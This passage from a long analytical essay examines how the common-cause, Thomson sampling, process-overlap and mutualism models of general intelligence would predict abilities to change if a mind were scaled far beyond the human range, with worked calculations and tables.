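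This explanation predicts that all abilities grow together. Hsu imagines a person who combines nearly perfect recall, extremely fast calculation, powerful geometric visualisation and the ability to follow several trains of thought. On the linear model, though, scores would rise less on tests with lower loadings on g. A rise of 30 standard deviations in g would raise scores by 24 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8, and by 12 on a test with a loading of 0.4.

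Even if the effects are perfectly additive, 100 standard deviations is probably too many. That figure is correct if the harmful and favourable forms are equally common, so that the average person has 5,000 variants to improve and a standard deviation is 50. Hsu's own evidence suggests that the harmful forms are rare, which lowers the figure to a little over 30. The calculation also treats all differences in ability as genetic. Deary and colleagues put the genetic share at about half across all ages and at 70% or slightly more in adults. At 70%, the genetic standard deviation is √0.7, or 0.84, of the total, and the maximum gain falls to about 26 standard deviations, which would still be far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

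The more important assumption is that the effects of the variants simply add up. Good evidence indicates that they nearly do within the human range. Among pairs raised together, IQ correlations rise roughly in line with genetic relatedness, from 0.05 for adoptive siblings to 0.47 for full siblings and 0.82 for identical twins. Deary and colleagues also cite research in which dominance, an interaction between a person's two copies of a gene, accounted for less than 4% of the variance in complex traits.

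Hsu explains why this would happen even if genes interact strongly. If a variant has a frequency of 10%, only about 1% of people have two copies of it, and any particular pair of rare variants seldom occurs in the same person. Most of the difference between two people therefore comes from variants acting one at a time. Hsu describes biology as "linear combinations of nonlinear gadgets", and people differ mainly in the combinations.

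### Whether the straight line continues

But this explanation also gives a reason to doubt the extrapolation. If additivity comes from the rarity of particular combinations, it does not show that genes act independently. The measured effect of a variant is its average effect in people who carry about 1,000 other harmful ones, and that effect might be quite different in someone who carried none. The blog post *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) ridicules the idea that turning every gene up to its maximum would produce a superhuman.

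A small change to Hsu's illustrative model shows how serious the problem is. Suppose each harmful variant does more damage the more of them a person already has, so that the total loss is proportional to the square of their number. If this curve has the same slope as Hsu's straight line at the human average, the two give these predictions, in standard deviations from the average:

| Harmful variants | Straight line | Curve |
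|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| 900 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| 0 | 31.6 | 15.8 |

For almost everyone alive, the predictions of the straight line and the curve differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which would be very hard to detect. At the far end, the curve gives half as much as the line. A more sharply bent curve could peak well before the last harmful variant was gone.

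Interactions between gene variants can also increase the gains. *Estimating directional epistasis* explains that selection speeds up when variants reinforce one another in the direction of change and slows down when they counteract one another. In a simulation in *Influence of epistasis on response to genomic selection using complete sequence data*, selection for higher values of a trait raised it by about 8 standard deviations when effects were additive and by 10 when genes interacted. Selection for lower values reduced it by only 2 and 1 standard deviations, respectively. The variants that raised the trait started out rare (17% frequency on average), so the trait had much more room to rise than to fall. If the variants that raise intelligence are already common, as Hsu believes, most of the room for change is downward.

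The main reply to the objection is that selective breeding has taken many traits far outside their original range. Hsu cites a maize experiment of more than 100 generations, in which the lines bred for high and low oil content now differ by about 32 of the original standard deviations. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. Broiler chickens, bred for meat, have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. Breeders achieved much of this with linear models, which also predict the milk yield of dairy cattle well. These results would be hard to explain if interactions between genes usually stopped progress after a few standard deviations.

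*Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, a study of monkeyflowers, helps explain why linear models work so well for breeders. It found that additive variance is largely sufficient to predict how a population responds to selection, even though interactions between genes contribute substantially to that variance. The additive effects of variants can change as the variants become more or less common, but breeders can measure them again in each generation, and they breed only from plants and animals that have survived. Someone who set all 10,000 variants at once would be relying on effects measured in a very different population.

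The maize result is also smaller than it first appears, because the 32 standard deviations are the gap between the high line and the low line, and the high line's rise above the starting point is only part of that gap. Oil content has a natural unit, so researchers can check the size of the increase, but no such check exists for an intelligence 30 standard deviations above average. Breeding successfully for one trait also does not show that others rise with it, so it is good evidence that a trait can go far beyond its natural range but much weaker evidence that a whole set of mental abilities would rise together.

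If all abilities depend on one common cause, g, then increasing g would raise them all. But this only works if the cause can keep increasing. Repairing damage, for example, can't raise abilities further once no damage is left. The effects of g also have to stay roughly linear. If abilities depended less on g as it rose, as ability differentiation (weaker correlations between tests among abler people) might suggest, each further increase in g would improve them less, and the factors specific to each ability would matter more.

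## What follows if tasks draw on overlapping sets of elements

Thomson's sampling explanation has no single quantity like g whose increase would raise every ability. A mind improves when its small elements become stronger or more numerous, and an ability rises only if its task uses the elements that improved. Whether all abilities rise together therefore depends on how much the tasks overlap in the elements they use.

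Thomson first made his case in 1916, using dice. Each die stands for one mental element, and each throw of all the dice stands for a new person. The person's score on one test is the total of some of the dice, and their score on another is the total of a different but overlapping set. Over many throws, the two totals correlate, even though each die falls independently of the others.

### How overlap produces a correlation

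The size of the correlation follows from counting the elements. Suppose there are N independent elements, and the strength of each varies between people with a variance of 1. Task j uses a share p_j of them, picked at random, and task k uses a share p_k. The variances of independent elements add up, so the two scores have variances of p_j × N and p_k × N. Only the elements that both tasks use contribute to the covariance, and on average there are p_j × p_k × N of these. The expected correlation is therefore

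r = (p_j × p_k × N) / √(p_j × N × p_k × N) = √(p_j × p_k)

For example, if one task uses 800 of 1,000 elements and another uses 200, they share about 160. The correlation is 160/√(800 × 200), or 0.4.

Thomson called the share p the "richness" of a test. A test's loading is √p, so its richness equals the share of its variance associated with g. We can therefore translate any one-factor table into shares of elements. At Spearman's preparatory school, the loadings of 0.96 for classics and 0.65 for music would mean that classics used 92% of the elements and music used 42%. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.62 between them, and Spearman observed 0.63.

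Spearman's check for a general factor cannot distinguish one from overlapping sets of elements. As Tredoux explains, Spearman took four tests at a time and compared products of their correlations, which should be equal if a single factor is responsible. In his school data, the correlation of classics with French times that of mathematics with music is 0.83 × 0.51, or 0.42. The correlation of classics with mathematics times that of French with music is 0.70 × 0.57, or 0.40. Under Thomson's formula, both products equal the square root of the product of the four tests' shares, so they should match just as well.

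Thomson concluded that "the laws of probability alone" would produce this pattern. Tredoux objects that the derivation also assumes that every element can contribute to every task. Two tasks could share any number of elements without correlating if the shared elements contributed nothing to one of them. The same assumption allows an improvement to spread from one ability to another when the mind is scaled.

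### The three changes when each task uses half the elements

In the example of 16 abilities, each task uses 500 of the 1,000 elements. If the strength of an element has a standard deviation of 1 point, a task score has a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4 points.

Change (a) strengthens every element. A gain of only 0.45 points in each adds about 224 points to every task, or 10 human standard deviations. So a mind whose elements were all slightly better than average would be far beyond any human at every task. No such person exists because the elements vary independently, so everyone has a mixture of strong and weak ones that largely cancel out in the total.

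If tasks use different shares p of the elements, strengthening every element equally produces gains proportional to √p, which is each task's loading on g. Raising g and leaving the specific parts alone would have the same effect. In *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, Deary, Cox and Ritchie think, as Tredoux does, that Thomson's mature theory may have been another way of stating Spearman's.

Change (b) strengthens only the 500 elements that task 1 uses. Any other task uses about 250 of these, so its score rises by about half as much. More generally, if the score on task 1 rises by one standard deviation, the score on another task rises by a fraction of a standard deviation equal to the correlation between the two. In the common-cause model, the other task's score would not rise.

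The working memory training studies count against this prediction, at least for gains that come from practice. Performance on the practised tasks rose by 0.8 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, other abilities should have risen by about 0.4, but they rose by less than 0.1. However, training may strengthen only a few of the elements that a task draws on.

Change (c) adds new elements, and its effect depends on which tasks can use them. If only task 1 can use them, only ability at task 1 rises. If they join the common pool, so that every task uses half of them, all abilities rise.

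| Change | Gain in task 1 | Gain in each other task |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen all 1,000 elements by 0.45 points | 10 | 10 |
| Strengthen the 500 elements of task 1 by 0.45 points | 10 | 5 |
| Add elements worth 224 points that only task 1 uses | 10 | 0 |

The gains are in human standard deviations. None of these changes lowers any ability, because strengthening an element never harms a task in this model. A tradeoff would require an added assumption, such as two tasks competing for the same elements at the same time.

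### A ceiling when elements are present or absent

So far the elements can become stronger without limit. If instead a person either has an element or lacks it, growth stops once all the elements are present. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of having each element, and each is worth one point. A task that uses 500 elements then has an average score of 250 and a standard deviation of 11.2, so the maximum of 500 is about 22 standard deviations above average. The maximum is 28 standard deviations above average for a task that uses 800 elements, and 14 for one that uses 200.

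The ceiling is much lower if people already have most of the elements. If each person has a 90% chance of having each element, the average on the 500-element task is 450, the standard deviation is 6.7, and the maximum is only 7.5 standard deviations above average. If there were only 100 elements, with 50 in each task, the maximum would be 2.4 standard deviations above average, and about one person in 200 would already have reached it. A high ceiling therefore requires a large number of elements, many of which the average person lacks. Thomson's later work assumed a huge number of elements, but nobody has counted them.

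Spearman argued that Thomson's theory left no room for differences between people, apparently because he thought it gave everyone the same number of bonds. *Measuring mental capacity* shows that the model does not need this assumption, and proposes a way to estimate the "power" of a person's brain from test scores. As Conway and colleagues describe this version, someone with more bonds has greater mental capacity. Differences between people would then be small examples of what happens when a mind gains elements.

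### Objections from narrow tests, unlike tests and brain damage

*A dynamical model of general intelligence* reports three objections to the sampling explanation from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two prominent defenders of the g factor. One is that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g. Under Thomson's formula, a test with a loading of 0.8 uses 64% of all the elements, and it is hard to see why a narrow test would need so many. A defender of the sampling explanation can answer that a test with narrow content may still require a lot of processing, but this can't be checked without an independent way to count the elements.

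Their next objection was that some unlike tests, such as scanning a display and scanning one's memory, correlate highly, while tests that look alike, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, can correlate only modestly. Overlapping elements can explain the modest correlation between the digit tasks. Suppose repeating digits forwards uses 100 elements, and repeating them backwards uses the same 100 plus 400 others. The correlation is then 100/√(100 × 500), or only 0.45, although the harder task includes the whole of the easier one. The high correlation between the scanning tasks is harder to explain. Either both use a large share of the mind's elements, in which case they should also correlate highly with most other tests, or they share particular elements for a reason that random sampling does not explain.

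Of the three objections, brain damage matters most for a forecast because it is change (b) in reverse. If an injury destroyed 100 of the 500 elements that task 1 uses, it would also destroy about 50 of the elements used by any other task, so every ability should suffer. But some injuries cause very specific impairments. If damage can lower one ability and spare the rest, an improvement could probably raise one ability alone, which would mean the model overestimates how far gains would spread.

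Thomson offered a possible answer in a 1939 symposium that Deary and colleagues quote, where he suggested that education and life organise the mind's bonds into "pools" or "clusters". Suppose all 16 tasks use one pool of 250 elements, and each task also has 250 of its own. Any two tasks share 250 of their 500 elements, so every correlation is still 0.5. But injuring or strengthening one task's own elements now affects only that task. The explanation can account for these separate effects, but only by becoming the common-cause model, with the shared pool in place of g.

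Jensen's position may not have been consistent. According to *A dynamical model of general intelligence*, he rejected sampling but used similar arguments when discussing whether g is a single thing, and allowed that g might not correspond to any one process.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, argued that Thomson's theory could compete with Spearman's on equal terms, both statistically and biologically, and questioned whether mutualism offered any advantage over either. Their statistical argument is sound, but it does not answer the objection from brain damage, which is about what happens when someone loses elements.

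Critics of sampling theory have softened too. Han van der Maas led the 2006 paper that presented the three objections as serious problems. Eleven years later, he and his colleagues wrote that sampling theory "is not easily dismissed", because it seems impossible to devise a test that measures only one thing. If so, some overlap between tests is inevitable.

### Growth in proportion to the number of elements

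Tredoux raises a different problem, that the model makes g grow in direct proportion to the number of bonds. He thinks diminishing returns are inescapable, and points out that brain size correlates with intelligence at only about 0.4 (the meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues put it at 0.24). He also compares this to statistics, where the information in a sample grows with the square root of its size.

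The correlation with brain size is weak evidence for this. Ability could rise in a straight line with the number of elements and still correlate weakly with brain volume, if volume is a poor guide to how many elements someone has. But the general point matters a great deal for a scaled mind. Take the version in which the average person scores 250 on a task, with a standard deviation of 11.2:

| Growth in the number of elements | Gain if ability is proportional | Gain if ability follows the square root |
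|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 22 | 9 |
| 100 times | 2,214 | 201 |

The gains are again measured in human standard deviations. They have no upper limit even under the square-root rule, so diminishing returns of this kind would slow the growth but not stop it.

Tredoux also asks what would happen if genetic engineering doubled a person's bonds overnight. In the model, a task could need either a fixed share of the elements or a fixed number. If it always uses half, it now uses 1,000 of 2,000, and the score doubles. If it always uses 500, the new elements go unused and the score stays the same. In that case each task would use only a quarter of the elements, so among minds of this size the correlations between tasks would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Human data cannot show which version is right, because both fit human correlations equally well.

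### The missing coordination

The model also leaves out how the elements work together. Independent elements could all work at the same time, so with enough of them, a mind would solve a hard problem as quickly as an easy one. Tredoux objects that complex problems have steps that depend on earlier steps. Something must divide up the task, stop the elements from all working on the same part, and combine the results. He thinks any account of how general intelligence operates must include this coordination.

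If he is right, extra elements would improve abilities that depend on many separate pieces of work much more than those that depend on long chains of reasoning, unless coordination improved as well. A thousand elements could each search one of a thousand documents, but the twentieth step of a proof cannot begin until the nineteenth is finished.

Thomson never claimed to describe a mechanism. In a passage that Tredoux quotes, he wrote that a bond meant only "some very simple aspect of the causal background", which could be inherited or learned, and that the combined action of several bonds need not be "the mere sum of their separate actions". His original argument about correlations allows for these qualifications, but a forecast based on the gains calculated above requires the elements to add up.

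### Control processes that limit success

Process overlap theory changes both the elements and the way they combine. It replaces Thomson's anonymous bonds with widely shared control processes and more specific ones, such as verbal or spatial processes. Conway and colleagues express the theory as a formula for the chance that a person answers a test item correctly:

chance of success = f(x₁) × f(x₂) × …, where f(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

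Each x belongs to one domain, such as control or spatial ability. It is the sum of the amounts by which the person's processes in that domain exceed the item's difficulty, weighted by how heavily the item depends on that domain. The function f converts this sum into a number between 0 and 1. A strong process can make up for a weak one in the same domain, because their contributions are added, but not for a weakness in another domain, because the results for different domains are multiplied.

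Suppose an item needs two spatial processes, and a person is 2 units above the required level on one and 1 unit below on the other. The total is 1, and f(1) is 0.73. If the person's control exactly matches the item's difficulty, the control term is f(0), which is 0.5. The chance of success is then 0.73 × 0.5, or 0.37. Perfect spatial ability would raise that chance only to 0.5.

A simplified version shows what this predicts for a scaled mind. Take one measure of control and two specific skills, at 0.9 and 0.6, and multiply control by each skill:

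| Control | Success on task A (skill 0.9) | Success on task B (skill 0.6) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Raising control from 0.5 to 1 doubles success on both tasks, but it also doubles the gap between them. The gap grows even more when measured in odds of success, which rise elevenfold on task A but only 3.5-fold on task B. Once control reaches 1, only better specific skills can improve performance.

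Raising a single skill, which is change (b), has the opposite limitation. With control at 0.5, raising the skill for task B from 0.6 to its maximum of 1 increases success on B from 0.30 to only 0.50, and success on task A does not change. Control would also limit the benefit of a new specific skill added as part of change (c). A developer who wanted a mind to be good at many things would therefore do best to raise control first and the separate skills afterwards.

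The theory also explains ability differentiation. Weak control limits performance on every task, so differences in control make scores rise and fall together. When control is plentiful, scores depend mostly on unrelated specific skills. A population of highly capable minds could therefore have a much weaker positive manifold than people do, even if each of them outperformed every human on every test.

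### Whether control can run out of use

The ceiling in the simplified version applies only to tasks of fixed difficulty. In the full formula, a harder item may demand more control. Someone whose control is 3 units above what an item requires has a value of 0.95 for the control part of that item. On an item that requires 5 units more than the first, the same person's value is 0.12. Additional control therefore remains useful if harder problems always require more of it, but stops being useful if they require only more knowledge or better spatial processing.

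Control would probably stay useful in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and losing track of the goal at any one of them ruins the result. A mind with a 99% chance of keeping track at each step has a 37% chance of completing the task. With a 99.9% chance at each step, it has a 90% chance of completing the task. This improvement would be almost invisible on a single step. Control could therefore seem to have reached its limit on short test items while lapses in control were still the main obstacle in longer work.

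It also matters whether control is one process or several. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* interprets the theory more strictly than the formula requires, so that one control process cannot make up for another either. If a task needed three control processes, each at 0.8, their product would be only 0.51. Perfecting one would raise it to 0.64, and the full benefit would require improving all three.

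Deary and colleagues doubt that such control processes explain anything, because researchers identify them from the same kinds of mental test that produce g. They argue that the processes may be g under another name. They also find the theory similar to a 1992 proposal by the psychologist Mike Anderson, which they compare to a cassette player, since a poor player spoils every tape, however good the recording. The comparison shows that a single general mechanism could limit performance just as several control processes could. For the forecast, the multiplication matters more than the number of processes, because it makes further control useless once control is no longer the limit.

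### Testing the role of control

Deary and colleagues tested one prediction of the theory on 681 people with an average age of about 73. The frontal lobes support control, so abilities should be more closely related in people whose frontal lobes have shrunk more. As predicted, a general factor accounted for more of the variance across 13 tests at the greatest level of shrinkage (an estimated 52.7%) than at the least (29.1%). But the estimates were so imprecise that the difference could have been due to chance, and the researchers suspected that the prediction merely restated ability differentiation.

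Frischkorn and von Bastian examined the control processes more directly in 2021. They used data from 237 adults aged 18 to 36 who had taken a large set of tests before a training study. Four tests measured fluid reasoning, for example by asking people to complete a pattern of figures. Twelve other tasks measured three kinds of control:

- Inhibition tasks required people to ignore misleading information, for example by naming the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour.
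- Shifting tasks required them to alternate between two rules, such as judging whether a digit was odd or even and whether it was larger or smaller than 5.
- Removal tasks required them to replace old items in memory with new ones. A cue showed which item to drop either 0.2 or 1.5 seconds before the new one appeared.

Each task had easier and harder conditions, so the researchers could separate a person's general speed from the extra time that control required. If process overlap theory is correct, the extra time for each kind of control should independently predict reasoning.

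The results gave the theory little support. People who were slower at removing old items reasoned somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.22), and so did those who slowed down more when a block of trials mixed two tasks (−0.16). The extra time people took to switch from one task to the other was unrelated to reasoning. The researchers could not measure inhibition as a general ability, because the four inhibition tasks had almost nothing in common except speed. Together, removal and mixing accounted for only about 7% of the differences in reasoning. General speed in the inhibition and shifting tasks predicted reasoning better than any of these measures of control. The measurable kinds of control were unrelated to one another, which did agree with the theory.

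The test was limited because it measured control only by reaction times, whereas scores on reasoning tests depend mainly on correct answers. Its statistical model also added the effects of the processes, but in the theory they multiply. This difference could matter because the sample was mostly well-educated young adults. If most of them had enough control for the reasoning items, the theory would predict that differences in control had little effect.

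A supporter of the theory could also say that general speed is a mixture of several independent processes, the same ones that the reasoning tests share. Frischkorn and von Bastian accept that this would reconcile their results with the theory, but they object that the same defence would work against almost any unfavourable result as long as nobody can measure a single process in isolation.

Conway and colleagues had published their own account of the measurement problem a few weeks earlier. They argued that the classic attention tasks are poor measures of how people differ, because psychologists designed them for experiments in which everyone shows the same effect. They also defended leaving the control processes unspecified, because researchers disagree about whether control is one broad ability or several, and the evidence does not clearly favour any view. Poor measures are a reasonable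 explanation for weak results, but because the control processes are unspecified, a developer cannot yet use the theory to decide what to improve.

Later research is divided. Burgoyne (2022) found that attention control had the highest loading on g and largely explained the correlations between other abilities, as the theory requires. Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025), in *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty*, concluded that researchers still struggle to establish attention control as a measurable trait, and that unreliable tests are not the reason. By contrast, *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* found that measures of attention control were reliable and correlated with one another, with working memory and with fluid reasoning. But it deliberately left out the kind of reaction-time difference that Frischkorn and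 von Bastian used, and some of its measures were more closely related to processing speed than earlier research had found.

If the shared limit turns out to be speed, the forecast is the same as if speed were the common cause, with gains mainly on tasks where time is short.

The shared limit may also change as a mind develops. *Beyond Structure and Change*, a study of how children's abilities grow, found that attention and control drove development in some phases, while in others the main bottleneck was higher-order reasoning or relational integration, the ability to combine several relations into one. Under the product rule, suppose control is 0.5, relational integration is 0.8 and a specific skill is 0.9, so that success is 0.36. Raising control to 1 doubles success to 0.72 and leaves integration as the weakest part. Improving integration would again raise every task that uses it, so abilities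 could keep growing together as one shared limit replaced another. They would diverge once the only remaining limits were ones that different tasks did not share.

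## What follows if abilities help one another grow

Mutualism explains the correlations by abilities helping one another grow, without requiring a common cause or shared elements. Each ability has its own limit, and help from the others carries it past that limit. A more capable mind could therefore have higher limits, or abilities that help one another more. Higher limits raise the abilities in proportion, but stronger help can have a far larger effect and, in the model, can make growth endless.

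### The growth equation

*A dynamical model of general intelligence* describes the growth of each ability with an equation from population biology:

rate of growth of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ × Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The remaining symbols have these meanings:

- aᵢ is the speed at which the ability grows.
- Kᵢ is the ability's own limit, the level it would reach without help. It stands mainly for biological constraints, such as the speed of neurons and the size of the neural system involved.
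- Mᵢⱼ is the coupling, the strength with which ability j helps ability i.

The first part of the equation describes an ability growing by itself. Growth is slow at first because there is little to build on, then speeds up, and then slows again near the limit. If the limit is 3, the bracket equals 0.9 when the ability is at 0.3, but only 0.1 when it is at 2.7. The second part adds the help from other abilities. Rearranging the equation shows where growth stops:

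rate of growth of xᵢ = (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) × (Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ − xᵢ)

The last bracket reaches zero when the ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives. There is one such condition for each ability, and solving them all together gives the steady state:

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

In this formula, x is the list of all the levels, K is the list of all the limits, M is the table of couplings, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

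In the example, 16 abilities have an average limit of 3 and are all coupled at 0.05. If every ability stood at its limit, each would receive 15 × 0.05 × 3, or 2.25, in help from the others. That gain lets each ability help the others more, which adds another 1.69, then 1.27, with each round three quarters as large as the one before. Together with the original 3, these gains total 12, so each ability ends at four times its limit. The paper supplies the formula and these settings, and the gains, multipliers and thresholds that follow are new calculations from them.

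The formula includes neither the speed of growth nor the starting level. A mind that learned ten times as fast would reach the same levels sooner and then stop improving. A boost to an ability's current level would fade unless the ability's limit, or the help it received from other abilities, also rose.

### Three simulated populations

The researchers simulated three populations of 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, to see whether help alone could produce the positive manifold. In the first, where people's 16 limits were unrelated and all the couplings were zero, the abilities hardly correlated.

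In the next population, the couplings were still zero but the limits correlated at 0.5. The abilities also correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data. This is the model's version of the common-cause explanation, because something must make one person's limits higher across abilities.

The last population is the mutualism example introduced earlier, with unrelated limits and every coupling set to 0.05. Its abilities also correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them equally well.

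In that population, people could have the same overall ability for different reasons. One might have exceptional resources for memory, another for language, and a third might have no weak points. If the model is right, there is no single quantity that a developer could raise to increase overall ability. The paper therefore suggests that the best way to refute the model would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g.

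### Raising the limits

Doubling all 16 limits, an instance of change (a), doubles every ability from 12 to 24. With the simulation's settings, each ability has a standard deviation of 0.68, so a gain of 12 points is about 18 human standard deviations. The abilities rise as long as the limits do, and the equation doesn't determine how far a designer could raise the limits.

Raising one limit by 1, which is change (b), lifts that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. The other 15 together gain 2.86, more than the ability that the change was meant to improve. But each of them gains only a sixth as much as it does:

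| Change | Gain in ability 1 | Gain in each other ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raise all 16 limits from 3 to 4.7 | 10 | 10 |
| Raise only the limit of ability 1, from 3 to about 9 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Raise all couplings from 0.05 to 0.056 | 10 | 10 |

The gains are in human standard deviations. For the same gain of 10 in the first ability, the others would gain nothing under the common-cause explanation and 5 under the sampling explanation. Because mutualism predicts that little of a gain in one ability spreads to the others, the weak transfer from working memory training is less of an objection to it than to sampling.

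Abilities can also diverge if the couplings are uneven. To reproduce the clusters found in real test scores, the researchers divided the 16 abilities into four groups, with couplings of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. Raising one ability's limit by 1 then raises that ability by 1.04, the other three in its group by 0.11 each and the remaining twelve by 0.05 each. Raising all four limits in one group by 1 raises each ability in that group by 1.37 and each of the others by 0.18. Improving only the verbal resources of such a mind would therefore raise its verbal abilities much more than its spatial ones.

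It would be hard to tell from the loadings on g which ability is best to improve. In two further simulations, with couplings that ranged from 0.005 to 0.08, the sixteenth ability had the highest loading on g. In one, it gave the most help to the others, and raising its limit by 1 would lift them by about 0.2 each on average. In the other, it received the most help, and the same change would lift the others by only about 0.1 each.

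### The threshold for unlimited growth

Strengthening the couplings, which is an instance of change (c), is far more powerful than raising the limits. In the table above, an increase of 12% in the couplings achieves as much as an increase of 57% in the limits. The reason is that each round of help is larger than before, and so is every round that follows from it. With equal couplings, the size of each round relative to the previous one is the coupling times the number of other abilities. The final level is therefore the limit multiplied by

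1 / (1 − coupling × (number of abilities − 1))

If the product in the brackets reaches 1, the rounds of help never shrink, and growth has no limit. With 16 abilities, this happens at a coupling of 1/15, or 0.067:

| Coupling | Final level, as a multiple of the ability's own limit | Correlation between abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 0.87 |
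| 0.065 | 40 | 0.99 |
| 0.067 | no limit | none, because there is no final level |

Adding abilities has the same effect as strengthening the couplings. If every coupling stays at 0.05, a mind with 18 abilities has a multiplier of 6.7, and one with 20 has a multiplier of 20. With 21, growth has no limit. A new ability has this effect only if it helps the others and they help it. One with no couplings would stay at its own limit of 3 while the rest reached 12 or more.

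In the version of the model where all the couplings are equal, a mind with stronger couplings would also improve by almost the same amount at everything. The gap between two abilities is the gap between their limits divided by (1 + coupling), and it hardly changes as the couplings strengthen. If one ability has a limit of 3 and another a limit of 4, they end up about 0.95 apart whether the multiplier is 4 or 40.

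With unequal couplings, growth stays limited if the largest eigenvalue of M is below 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which each successive round of help eventually grows or shrinks. A tightly connected group of abilities can push it above 1 by itself. For example, four abilities coupled to one another at 0.34 give an eigenvalue of at least 3 × 0.34, or 1.02. They would grow without limit and leave behind any ability they did not help, directly or through others.

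### How close humans would be to the threshold

A multiplier of 40 is impossible for humans with 16 equally coupled abilities, because their test scores would correlate at 0.99. But the multiplier that a correlation of 0.5 implies depends on how many abilities we assume:

| Number of abilities | Coupling needed for a correlation of 0.5 | Multiplier | Increase in couplings that would reach the threshold |
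|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.050 | 4 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.0091 | 10 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.00097 | 32 | 3% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The simulation used 16 abilities for convenience, while Carroll's hierarchy has more than 80 narrow ones, and the basic processes behind them could be even more numerous. If there are about 100 abilities and they all help one another equally, humans are close to the threshold, and making each ability 11% more helpful to the others would let the mind grow without limit.

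Unbounded growth is more likely to be a fault in the equation than a property of minds. The paper calls it unrealistic and advises against couplings that cause it. A footnote quotes the ecologist Robert May, who described the same result in models of cooperating species as an "orgy of mutual benefaction". Quanta Magazine's *How Nature Defies Math in Keeping Ecosystems Stable* (2018) reports that in simulations, pairs of species that depend on each other sometimes do so well that everything else can go extinct.

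The objection from realism is weaker for a designed mind than for a person. Human abilities level off, so human couplings must be below the threshold if the equation is right, but another mind's couplings might still exceed it. The equation also assumes that abilities help one another with constant strength, however far they have grown, which is a better reason for doubt.

### Noise and diminishing help

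The same footnote suggests that tiny amounts of environmental noise would prevent unbounded growth, and credits the mathematician Xuerong Mao and others. *Environmental Brownian Noise Suppresses Explosions in Population Dynamics*, by Mao, Marion and Renshaw, proves a result of this kind, but it is less reassuring than the footnote implies.

One of their examples has two species, each with a limit of 1 and a coupling of 2, twice the threshold for a pair. If both start at a level of 1, they reach 4.7 after 0.5 units of time and 10 after 0.6, then become infinite at 0.69. Mao and colleagues show that populations cannot become infinite this way if the strengths of the interactions fluctuate at random, however slightly. The fluctuations matter more as the population grows, so a large enough population will eventually suffer a catastrophic crash. When they simulated a single species with runaway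 growth and added noise, its population stayed fairly low most of the time, with occasional surges.

Noise therefore keeps the population from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it does this by making the population crash, not by holding it steady at a high level. A mind governed by this equation would keep losing its abilities after each surge. The proof also requires noise in the strengths of the interactions, including each species' effect on itself, and nobody has shown that mental abilities fluctuate in this way.

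A more plausible constraint is that help diminishes as abilities grow. A person's first 1,000 words probably do more for their reasoning than the next 1,000, and at some point new words may do nothing for it. Suppose no ability can receive more than 9 points of help in total, which is what the average person in the example receives. Doubling all the limits from 3 to 6 would then raise each ability to 15 instead of 24. Raising one limit further would improve only that ability, because the others would already be receiving the maximum help.

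If abilities help one another less as they grow, they would be more likely to diverge in a mind far beyond the human range. They would improve one another until the help ran out, and then each would depend on its own limit. The same abilities would correlate strongly among humans, who might still be at levels where improving one ability helps the others a lot.

### Abilities that hinder one another

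The couplings can also be negative, and then the model produces tradeoffs. Suppose two abilities each hinder the other with a coupling of −0.2. Raising the limit of one by 1 raises that ability by 1.04 and lowers the other by 0.21. If both limits are 10, both abilities settle at 8.3. If a designer raises one limit to 50 and leaves the other at 10, the ability with the limit of 10 falls to zero.

Raising both limits together avoids this tradeoff. If both go from 10 to 20, both abilities double, from 8.3 to 16.7. So the same mind can show a tradeoff when only one limit rises and joint growth when both do. If two equally matched abilities hinder each other more strongly, with couplings below −1, they cannot coexist, and the one that starts higher reduces the other to zero.

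*A dynamical model of general intelligence* mentions competition for time and other resources. More of these resources would ease this kind of conflict. Someone with ten hours a week for study can add an hour of chess only by dropping an hour of something else, but someone with a hundred hours could increase both. A scaled-up mind would face the same tradeoffs as a person only if its time, memory or energy grew more slowly than the demands on them. Conflicts that do not come from scarcity would remain. For instance, the paper notes that some processes in language learning might require certain constraints, so a better memory might not always be an advantage.

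Tradeoffs between abilities can exist even if all the correlations across people are positive. The researchers drew the couplings at random, with an average of 0.05, and gradually made them more variable. Even when about a fifth of the couplings were negative, the correlations averaged about the same as before and the positive manifold remained, though more factors were needed to describe the data.

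A conflict between two abilities can be hard to see in the correlations. If the 16 abilities are coupled at 0.05, except for two that hinder each other at −0.15, those two would still correlate at 0.11 among people, because both get help from the other 14. But raising the limit of one by 1 would lower the other by 0.06 and raise each of the remaining 14 by 0.15. Someone who looked only at the correlations would expect the two to rise together.

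Conflicts might also become more common as a mind develops. Another simulation represented growing specialisation by keeping the average coupling constant while some couplings strengthened and others weakened or turned negative. Some abilities began to decline as soon as the main period of growth ended. If scaling a mind continued this process, tradeoffs that are rare among humans could become normal.

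### The strength of g at different ages

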